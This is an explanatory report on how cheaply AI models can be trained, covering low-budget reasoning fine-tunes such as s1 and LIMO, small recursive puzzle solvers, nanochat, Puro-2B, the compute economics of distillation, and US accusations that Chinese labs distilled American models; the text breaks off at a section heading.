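A model with modest abilities can be trained with very little text and compute. The BabyLM organisers' own version of GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, including repeats. That is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would take an hour on one H100 and cost $2. At the same hourly rate, phi-1's main training run would cost about $600, excluding the cost of the text GPT-3.5 generated for it.

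Training a model with broad abilities on less text gets very expensive. Suppose a developer had 4 trillion tokens and wanted the benefit of 15 trillion, about what V3 used. If the ensemble experiment scaled up in proportion, the developer would have to train five models, each with 28 trillion parameters, for 16 passes over the text. This would take 5.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP and cost about $86 billion. Nobody would do it that way, and the proportions might be more favorable at that scale, but the cost would have to fall more than 10,000-fold to match V3's $5.6 million.

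Fine-tuning a model on about a thousand examples still relies on a base model that has already trained on trillions of tokens. Text from a stronger model can reduce the amount a developer needs, but somebody else has paid to train that model.

Running out of text is mainly a problem for the richest developers. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. A developer with V3's budget can still find enough text. The K2-Horizon team, for instance, has publicly released 21.6 terabytes of training data. Text is also one of the cheapest ingredients for developers with little money, so they have little reason to use scarce compute to reduce the amount they need.

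## What models trained for a few hundred dollars show

In early 2025, several university groups released reasoning models that had cost them a few hundred dollars or less to train. Some beat o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, at competition mathematics. The groups paid for only the last stage of training, because each started from a model that someone else had pretrained. Researchers have also trained small models from scratch for similar sums, but those models are either good at one kind of puzzle or weak at almost everything.

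### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to produce a strong reasoning model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 hard questions with worked solutions. One of Google's Gemini models wrote the solutions, including the long reasoning before each answer. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which cost $14 at $2 each.

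They also made the model reason for longer. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait". The model then carries on and often corrects a mistake.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same model and used 817 problems, picked from tens of millions by discarding those that existing models could easily solve. The solutions came from people and several models, including R1. Training probably cost about as much as it did for s1, which used slightly more examples.

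NovaSky, a group at Berkeley, released *Sky-T1* (2025) shortly before both. It used the same starting model but trained it on 17,000 examples written with the help of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. According to NovaSky's *Sky T1 32B Preview* (2025), training took 19 hours on eight H100s. The group put the cost at $450, or about $3 per GPU-hour.

| Score before and after | s1 | LIMO | Sky-T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
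| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7% → 56.7% | 16.5% → 57.1% | 16.7% → 43.3% |
| MATH500 (easier competition problems) | 84.0% → 93.0% | 79.4% → 94.8% | 76.2% → 82.4% |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 49.0% → 59.6% | 48.0% → 66.7% | 45.5% → 56.8% |

The "before" scores differ by ten points on the AIME, although they all belong to the same model. The three groups ran it with different settings, and each of the exam's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Gains of 27 to 41 points are still too large to be noise. The "Wait" trick accounts for only two of the extra problems that s1 solved.

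The improvement extended to unfamiliar problems. LIMO's training set contained no Chinese, but its score on a Chinese mathematics contest rose from 27% to 75%. In science, however, the cheap models fell short of o1-preview, which scored 73.3% on GPQA in the *s1* and *LIMO* comparisons.

For TinyZero, also from Berkeley, a team led by Jiayi Pan took a base model with 3 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning on multiplication and on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Software can check every answer, so the training needed no worked solutions. The project page, *TinyZero*, reports that the model learned to check its own work and search through alternatives, and that the training cost less than $30.

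The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team claimed to have replicated R1. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* was more accurate, because Pan's team had reproduced the training method behind R1-Zero, on two tasks. DeepSeek's own R1-Zero run cost about $202,000 and trained a far larger model on a much wider range of problems.

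### Drawing out what is already there

The usual explanation for why a thousand examples make so much difference is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, proposed in *LIMA* (2023). Under this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and abilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches it which style and format to use. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good answers. In a study that *OpenScholar* (2024) describes, people judged the resulting model's answers to be as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of cases.

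LIMA was mostly about how an assistant should answer. Muennighoff, Ye and their colleagues extended the idea to reasoning. They argue that a model trained on trillions of tokens has already processed a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activates the ability to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which revisits the s1 experiment, also concludes that this ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

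The best evidence for this is a comparison in *LIMO*. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, against 57.1% for the newer Qwen2.5 model. Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen1.5 models on 3 trillion tokens (*Qwen2 Technical Report*, 2024) and the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). The newer data also contained more and better mathematics and code.

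Two results from s1 suggest that the model learned little mathematics from its training examples. Using all 59,000 available examples instead of the best 1,000 raised the AIME score by only one problem. An automatic grader also judged just 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. If the model had been learning mathematics from these solutions, the errors should have made it perform worse, but wrong solutions can still show how to work through a problem at length.

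Other results suggest that not just any small set of examples will do. When s1 was trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, it scored 36.7% on AIME instead of 50.0% (both without "Wait"). In the LIMO experiments, training on 100,000 less carefully chosen solutions lowered the model's average over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%. Ye and colleagues argue that good examples act as templates for using knowledge the model already has. That may be right, but the hypothesis is hard to refute because they can blame any failure on the examples or the pretraining.

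*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) similarly criticises people on both sides for using words like "knowledge" and "capabilities" without defining them. It proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. In that spirit, one can ask how much more information a pretrained model needs to do a task well. For s1 it was very little, 4.7 million tokens of examples compared with 18 trillion tokens in pretraining.

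Alibaba had already put Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct through supervised fine-tuning and several stages of reinforcement learning, so some of the ability that the thousand examples drew out may have come from that training rather than from pretraining.

### What s1 cost, with its starting model

The standard formula, 6ND, roughly estimates the compute Alibaba used for pretraining. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter model on all 18 trillion tokens, pretraining took 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The fine-tuning run processed 4.7 million tokens five times, which took about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

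| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | $5.5 million, at 35% utilization | Alibaba |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | $14, from the reported hours | The s1 team |

Pretraining took roughly 770,000 times as much compute as the later training step that made the news. Even the $5.5 million figure excludes the cost of Alibaba's experiments and post-training.

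A newcomer who wants to build a model like s1 doesn't have to cover Alibaba's training costs, because Alibaba gives the weights away. The newcomer pays only the $14, plus the cost of getting good examples. That is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to adapt a model to its own work. It doesn't show what the company would pay if nobody had released a suitable model, and $14 won't buy a better model than the open ones allow.

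Producing good examples also cost money. Before choosing 1,000 examples, the s1 team had Gemini write solutions to 59,000 questions, which came to about 210 million tokens of reasoning. Two Qwen models then attempted the questions so that the team could drop the easy ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts. A comparison run on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, or about $790, which is 56 times the cost of the final run. But the team released the examples, so others can skip this work too.

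### Results on new problems

Students sat the 2025 AIME in February of that year, too late for its problems to be in Qwen2.5's training data. That makes it a useful check on the low-cost models. Muennighoff and colleagues report these scores, with s1 and s1.1 running without the "Wait" trick:

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000, from Gemini | 50.0% | 26.7% |
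| s1.1 | The same questions, solved by R1 | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| LIMO | 817, from several sources | 56.3% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen 32B | 800,000, from R1 | 58.3% | 49.6% |
| R1 | Far more than 800,000 | 79.8% | 70.0% |

The original s1 fell 23 points on the new exam, losing nearly half its score. The exam may have been harder, since R1 also dropped ten points, but that wouldn't explain so large a fall. When the team replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's and changed nothing else, most of the loss disappeared. The retrained model, s1.1, did as well on the new exam as a model that DeepSeek had trained on 800 times as many examples. The improvement suggests that it matters a lot which model writes the solutions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning only unlocks an existing skill.

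With a single run on 30 AIME problems, luck could still account for several points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested a range of low-cost models under the same conditions, running each on the AIME ten times. Changing only the hardware shifted some AIME scores by up to 8 points.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions worked well in these tests. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the s1.1 examples raised its score from 12.3% to 19.0% on the 2024 exam and from 7.3% to 21.0% on the 2025 exam.

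Low-budget reinforcement learning did worse. *LIMR* (2025) had reported that training on 1,389 well-chosen problems worked as well as training on 8,523. In the retest, LIMR's model scored ten points higher than its starting model on the 2024 exam (30.7% against 20.7%) and slightly lower on the 2025 exam (7.8% against 8.7%). The retest confirmed a gain on MATH500, but Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same starting model scored higher. Another project, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but the retest found no significant improvement. One exception was DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that improved by about eight points on both exams.

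The retest shows that many of the low-cost successes without a teacher model came partly from preparing for a particular exam. The retested models were very small, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning fails on larger ones.

### Puzzle solvers trained from nothing

A stronger challenge to the importance of scale came from models with no pretraining. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore company Sapient, describes a network of 27 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of s1. It scored about 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) says the result "challenged conventional wisdom that reasoning capability requires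 massive scale".

The model, HRM, drafts an answer and then refines it over several rounds. In each round, a slow "planner" and a fast "worker" take turns updating the model's internal state. Sapient attributed HRM's performance to this two-level design, which it said was inspired by the brain.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, checked the claim. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of puzzles, a respectable score for its size. Training and testing together cost $148.50. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it solved 2%. ARC Prize then changed one part of the method at a time to find out what produced the score:

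- An ordinary Transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM, so the two-level design mattered little.
- Refining the draft mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- HRM had trained on 960 puzzles, including the example pairs from the 400 puzzles in the test. When ARC Prize trained it on only those 400, the score fell just ten points, to 31%. Most of the ability therefore came from practising on the test puzzles' own examples, with little carried over from other puzzles.

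HRM never trained on the answers it had to give, so this wasn't cheating. But it receives each puzzle as a grid with an identification number, and it can only handle puzzles whose numbers appeared in its training, so it has to be trained again before it can attempt a new one. The "1,000 examples" also become nearly a million variants, because the method rotates, flips and recolours each puzzle up to 1,000 times. ARC Prize found that 300 variants per puzzle worked almost as well.

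HRM has the same weakness in Sudoku. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) trained it on the usual 9×9 grids. It solved 64% of new 9×9 grids but none of the 4×4 grids, which are trivial for a person who knows the rules. On the 4×4 grids it filled in 29% of the empty cells correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing one of four digits.

Researchers have since made these models smaller and better. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC competition. By November 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) listed seven further designs, most of which change how the network refines its answer.

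*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, treats such networks as a way of searching for a program that solves one task, with the program stored in the network's weights. On that view, their small size is less surprising, because a network that only represents the rules of some grid puzzles doesn't need to store knowledge of languages, history or chemistry.

### A chatbot for $100

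Nanochat, by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, is a compact set of programs for building a chatbot from scratch. Willison (2025) reported that four hours of training on eight H100s, which together rent for about $24 an hour, produces a model that can hold a conversation. At that rate, the training costs about $96. Willison described a sample of the model's output as "almost coherent".

nanochat will respond to a question on any subject, which HRM can't do, but the answers are mostly wrong. According to *nanochat*, the $100 model scored 31.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. It solved 4.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, or 7.6% after reinforcement learning, and 8.5% of the short programming tasks in HumanEval. Karpathy himself says that $100 is not enough for a good ChatGPT clone.

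By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model slightly better than GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, in three hours for $73. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* estimates that the original cost $43,000, so the price had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. This is a clear case of a very old capability becoming cheap. The run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/76,000 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

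### How far a few thousand dollars goes

Puro-2B, from August 2026, may be the most capable general model that anyone has trained from scratch on such a budget. Luo, Cui and colleagues (*Puro-2B*, 2026) trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens for $6,900. It averaged 43.5% on four tests of mathematics and programming, close to the 47.5% scored by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had released about two years earlier. It scored 60% on school mathematics.

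Puro-2B took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, as estimated by the 6ND formula. That is a tenth of the compute used for the Qwen model, if Qwen was trained on the full 18 trillion tokens. A tenfold reduction in two years is about threefold a year, well within the range of other estimates of progress.

Much of the low price comes from the hardware. Luo and colleagues used Nvidia's RTX 5090, a chip for gaming computers, and valued it at $0.31 an hour by spreading the purchase price and electricity over five years. The same run would cost about $27,000 at the $2 an hour and 35% utilization used for s1's starting model. Because of Nvidia's licence terms, hardly anyone rents these chips out publicly, so a newcomer would probably have to buy them. An investment firm supplied computing for the project, and the team modified Nvidia's software to let the chips communicate faster.

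Luo and colleagues are unusually open about what the $6,900 leaves out, which includes data preparation, small trial runs, failed runs, post-training and staff time. They present the figure as the price of repeating a finished recipe, and someone with the right chips could repeat it because they published the data, code and weights.

For a few thousand dollars or less, a developer can add a valuable skill to a free model, build a specialist for a narrow kind of problem, or train a general model about as good as a small one from two years earlier. Nobody has used such a budget to train a general model from scratch that comes near the frontier. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took nearly 600 times as much compute as pretraining Puro-2B, and Puro-2B's methods reduced the compute it needed by perhaps a factor of ten.

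## How much cheaper models owe to the outputs of stronger ones

Training the s1 model in competition mathematics cost $14, partly because a Google model had already written the worked solutions it was trained on. US officials say the leading Chinese models have also depended on the outputs of stronger models, on a much larger scale. If so, a newcomer without a stronger model to learn from would have to spend more than the published costs suggest.

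### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, each position in a text has one right answer, the token that really came next. In the classic form of distillation, the developer runs the teacher over the same text and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use this loss:

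**loss = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)**

Here p(a) is the probability the teacher gives to token a, q(a) is the probability the student gives it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. On the text "The capital of Australia is Canberra", ordinary training only raises the student's probability for "Canberra" as the last word. A teacher that gives "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 7% and "banana" almost nothing also shows the student that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "banana" isn't. Researchers don't agree on why distillation works, but this extra information about wrong answers is one common explanation.

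Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders generally collect the teacher's written answers to a set of questions and fine-tune the student to predict them, as they would with answers written by people. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it in training.

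In *on-policy* distillation, the student generates an answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it gets little of when it only copies good answers. A simpler version uses a single overall score from the teacher as the reward in reinforcement learning.

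| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | Usually people | Probabilities for every possible next token | The teacher's weights or its probabilities |
| Written answers | The teacher | Finished answers | The answers |
| On-policy, token by token | The student | Probabilities at each token of the draft | The teacher's weights or its probabilities |
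| On-policy, overall mark | The student | A score for the whole answer | Any model that can grade |

All of these save the student's developer much of the search for good behaviour. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The total was 5.3 million attempts, many of them failures. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 finished samples. If those samples were as long as s1's, one pass over them with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and cost $1,200 at $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization.

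### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

Early attempts at copying a leading model were disappointing. In 2023 many people believed that anyone could fine-tune a free model on ChatGPT's answers and nearly match it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

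A test of factual knowledge, Natural Questions, gave a very different picture:

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad range of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions similar to the test | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT's own score | 31 | 31 |

Training models to imitate ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks taught them its style but made them less accurate. Before this training, the model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards it did so in 81%. Training on a narrow task worked much better, closing almost two-thirds of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT on one test.

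Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps more than additional imitation data. Their base models were far weaker than ChatGPT, and their imitation data was mostly ordinary chat replies, so their results don't show what a strong base model can learn from long worked solutions. They expected that a developer whose base model was as good as a competitor's could easily copy the competitor's behaviour. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which pretrain very large models of their own, are closer to that situation than the developers who fine-tuned small models in 2023.

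### What R1's students learned

Reasoning turned out to transfer well. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek distilled R1 into existing Qwen and Llama models, some as small as 1.5 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on its outputs. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a small model, without R1's outputs. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that the distilled model averaged 71.6 across several benchmarks and the other 58.5. But when the French company Mistral made a similar comparison, its distilled model scored 60.7 and its reinforcement-learning model 58.9. Learning from a teacher added about 13 points in DeepSeek's comparison and less than two in Mistral's. The companies used different teachers, students and training methods, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

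A distilled model can also gain abilities that its base model lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could solve a problem at all by giving them many attempts and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 clearly beat its base model, however many attempts both had. The researchers concluded that the distilled model had learned new ways of reasoning from R1, whereas the reinforcement learning they tested stayed within the base model's limits. This is evidence against the view that fine-tuning only draws out abilities gained in pretraining.

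Larger models may not need a teacher to learn to reason. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to R1's 79.8%. R1-Zero was much worse than R1 at following instructions, scoring 46.6% against 83.3% on one test. DeepSeek needed further training stages to fix that.

Even R1-Zero may have benefited indirectly from other developers' models. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3, R1-Zero's base model, only on web pages and e-books. It says some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it did not include such text intentionally. Nobody has measured how much these pages helped.

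### When distillation saves compute

Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the teacher already exists. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and compared distillation with ordinary pretraining. With the usual approximation for the cost of running a model, the compute for distillation is

**C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T**

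N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. In this invented example, an 8-billion-parameter student trains on 1 trillion tokens with the help of a 70-billion-parameter teacher, which trained on 15 trillion.

| Part of the work | Term | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × N_S × D_S | 4.8 × 10²² | $77,000 |
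| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2 × N_T × D_S | 1.4 × 10²³ | $225,000 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × N_T × D_T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $10.1 million |

A developer that already has the teacher pays about $300,000, or less if it stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for several students, while one that has to train the teacher first pays over $10 million.

Busbridge and colleagues found that when a teacher model already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training for the same compute, but only up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training did as well or better. When they included the compute used to train the teacher and used the teacher for just one student, ordinary training always did better. Training a teacher can still make sense if it will also serve customers or teach several students.

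In some experiments, improving the teacher model eventually made the student model worse, because the stronger teacher was harder for the student to imitate. This *capacity gap* means that a developer of small models may gain little by copying the best model available.

The formula fitted the results to within about 1%, but the researchers measured only loss on English web text, in small models that learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Their results are a good guide to when the teacher's cost matters, though they can't show how much a large model gains from training on another company's written solutions.

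### Documented cases and accusations

Some Chinese developers have openly described training on American models' outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, expanded them to 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. These papers don't show how much distillation contributed to the companies' best models.

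The claims about the best models come mainly from competitors and the US government. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges were mostly about coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers, which would supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions, based on technical records and, for MiniMax, on timing that matched the company's product plans. It described this evidence but did not publish the records.

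The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the students gained. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, MiniMax collected about 65 billion tokens. At the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic later charged for Fable 5, those tokens would have cost $3.3 million, about 2% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending over twelve months. DeepSeek would have collected 750 million tokens, worth less than $40,000. But a developer can gain far more from a set of answers than it paid for them, as s1 did with only a thousand answers.

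Anthropic also wrote that the three companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities from American models, but it gave no figure. It competes with all three companies and used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Still, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that MiniMax valued having a strong model to learn from.

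In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data.

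Their case about DeepSeek's $5.6 million has a problem with dates. They list twelve American models as teachers for V3 and R1, but at least eight, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had released both. Those eight could have helped with later versions of V3 and R1, but not with the training run that the $5.6 million covers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, came out early enough to have helped with that run.

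China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and common, but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. The benefit does run both ways, though the Chinese companies chose to release those models for others to use.

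Reuters's sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a measurement. A good test would be to train the same large model twice, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without. So far, researchers have made such comparisons only with much smaller models.

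### DeepSeek-V4's own teachers

Developers also distil models that they trained themselves, so evidence of distillation isn't always evidence of borrowing. To make V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding, following instructions and other areas. It fine-tuned each one on examples and then improved it with reinforcement learning. More than ten of these specialists then taught a single student by on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss as

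**loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacher i)**

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from a teacher's, and wᵢ is the weight given to that teacher. The student learns mathematics mainly from the mathematics specialist and programming mainly from the coding specialist. DeepSeek has the teachers' model weights, so it can compare probabilities for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Many developers compare probabilities only for the token the student chose, which takes less computation, but DeepSeek says this often makes training unstable.

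For V3.2, DeepSeek used one stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects. In V4, it replaced that stage with distillation, which avoided some of the performance loss that can occur when a developer combines many skills in one model. DeepSeek still had to pay for all the specialists, and a cost figure for the final student alone would leave them out, just as V3's $10,000 for post-training left out the R1-series model used to teach it reasoning.

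DeepSeek's use of its own models as teachers doesn't rule out earlier help from another developer's models. DeepSeek describes the specialists' first examples only as high-quality data for each field, so their source is unclear.

### Does needing a teacher make the low cost unreal?

Just Security, an online publication on law and policy, sets out the sceptics' argument that Chinese developers owe their apparent efficiency partly to good engineering and partly to answers taken from American models. The sceptics may well be right, but a company that learns from Claude's answers really does have lower costs, because it doesn't have to pay for Claude's development. The saving depends on someone else having built a stronger model and on the answers being available for much less than that model cost to develop.

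Whether distillation saves compute overall depends on whether the teacher model has other uses. If Anthropic had trained Claude only to teach one Chinese model, Busbridge and colleagues' results suggest that training both would have used more compute than training the Chinese model directly. But Anthropic trains Claude to sell to its own customers, and would do so even if nobody distilled it, so the extra compute that distillation requires is small. Distillation could still do indirect harm if cheap competitors take so many customers that the leading companies can't afford to develop the next model.

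The agencies' phrase "true cost" can therefore include either the price of the stronger models' answers or the cost of developing those models. The answers would probably add little to V3's $5.6 million, unless DeepSeek collected far more of them than Anthropic has reported. Development would add a great deal, but a follower doesn't have to pay for it while those models exist.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

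Gudibande and colleagues expected a model that imitates another to be roughly limited by the original's abilities. R1's 32-billion-parameter student fits this. It scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME in DeepSeek's own tests, against R1's 79.8%, and lower still in the s1 team's comparison. But in some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the student had a lower loss than its teacher. A student with several teachers, like V4, can also be better overall than any one of them.

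Reinforcement learning is another way for a student model to surpass its teacher. Software that runs the student's program or checks its answer will reward a correct solution even if the teacher could never have found it. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs, Kimi K3 may have surpassed its teacher at front-end coding, where it beat Anthropic's best public models in Arena's tests.

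To build a model that surpasses its teacher, a developer has to do the search that distillation let it avoid, including the failed attempts. It might still be better placed than a developer starting from nothing, because it has saved money up to that point, but in developing new abilities it faces much the same problem as any other leader.

### If access to teachers ended

If the leading companies stopped all distillation of their models tomorrow, followers would keep what they had already learned and could still train on existing collections of answers and on the outputs of strong open-weight models. R1, which anyone can download, gave better training answers to s1's questions than the Gemini model the s1 team first used. Cheap models at roughly today's level would still be possible.

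New abilities would be harder to copy, so followers would have to develop more of them through their own experiments, specialists and human-written examples. This may be affordable in mathematics and programming, since software can check the answers and R1-Zero's training cost only about $202,000 beyond the cost of its base model. DeepSeek says reliable rewards are much harder to design for tasks such as writing, so a teacher's examples and grades may matter more there. But when training V4, DeepSeek had the model itself grade such tasks using written criteria and a few human judgements, which might reduce the need for an outside teacher.

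The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A developer that had mostly copied would suffer more from losing access to stronger models than one with a strong research programme. Losing access would also make compute more important, because reinforcement learning without a teacher takes many more attempts, though Anthropic notes that even distillation takes advanced chips when done on a large scale.

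A real cut-off from stronger models' outputs would give better evidence than the present accusations. If followers then took much longer to match new abilities while spending the same amount, that would suggest they had relied heavily on those outputs. If the delay hardly changed, that would support the two people who told Reuters that distillation was only one factor. The comparison would be imperfect, because followers could still learn from one another's open models and the leaders' pace might change at the same time.

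## How close lower-spending developers come to the frontier

In late 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the leading closed models by one measure. On a set of new and mostly private tests, it scored 46 and the top model scored 58.

### How many months behind

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model's reasoning trailed the frontier by about three to six months. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek had little reason to exaggerate the lag, but its estimate covers only reasoning. V4-Pro also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro in factual knowledge. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools),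 V4-Pro approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about five months old.

Outsiders estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight score on a test and checking how long ago a closed model first reached it. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, applied this method to the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks, calculated the same way, had stayed just under five months throughout.

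On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Amazon has plenty of money, so a small budget isn't the only reason a developer can lag.

These figures are close to Epoch AI's average of four months for open-weight models. The lag grows between releases, so a model that is three months behind the frontier when it comes out will be five months behind two months later, unless its developer improves it.

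### How many points behind

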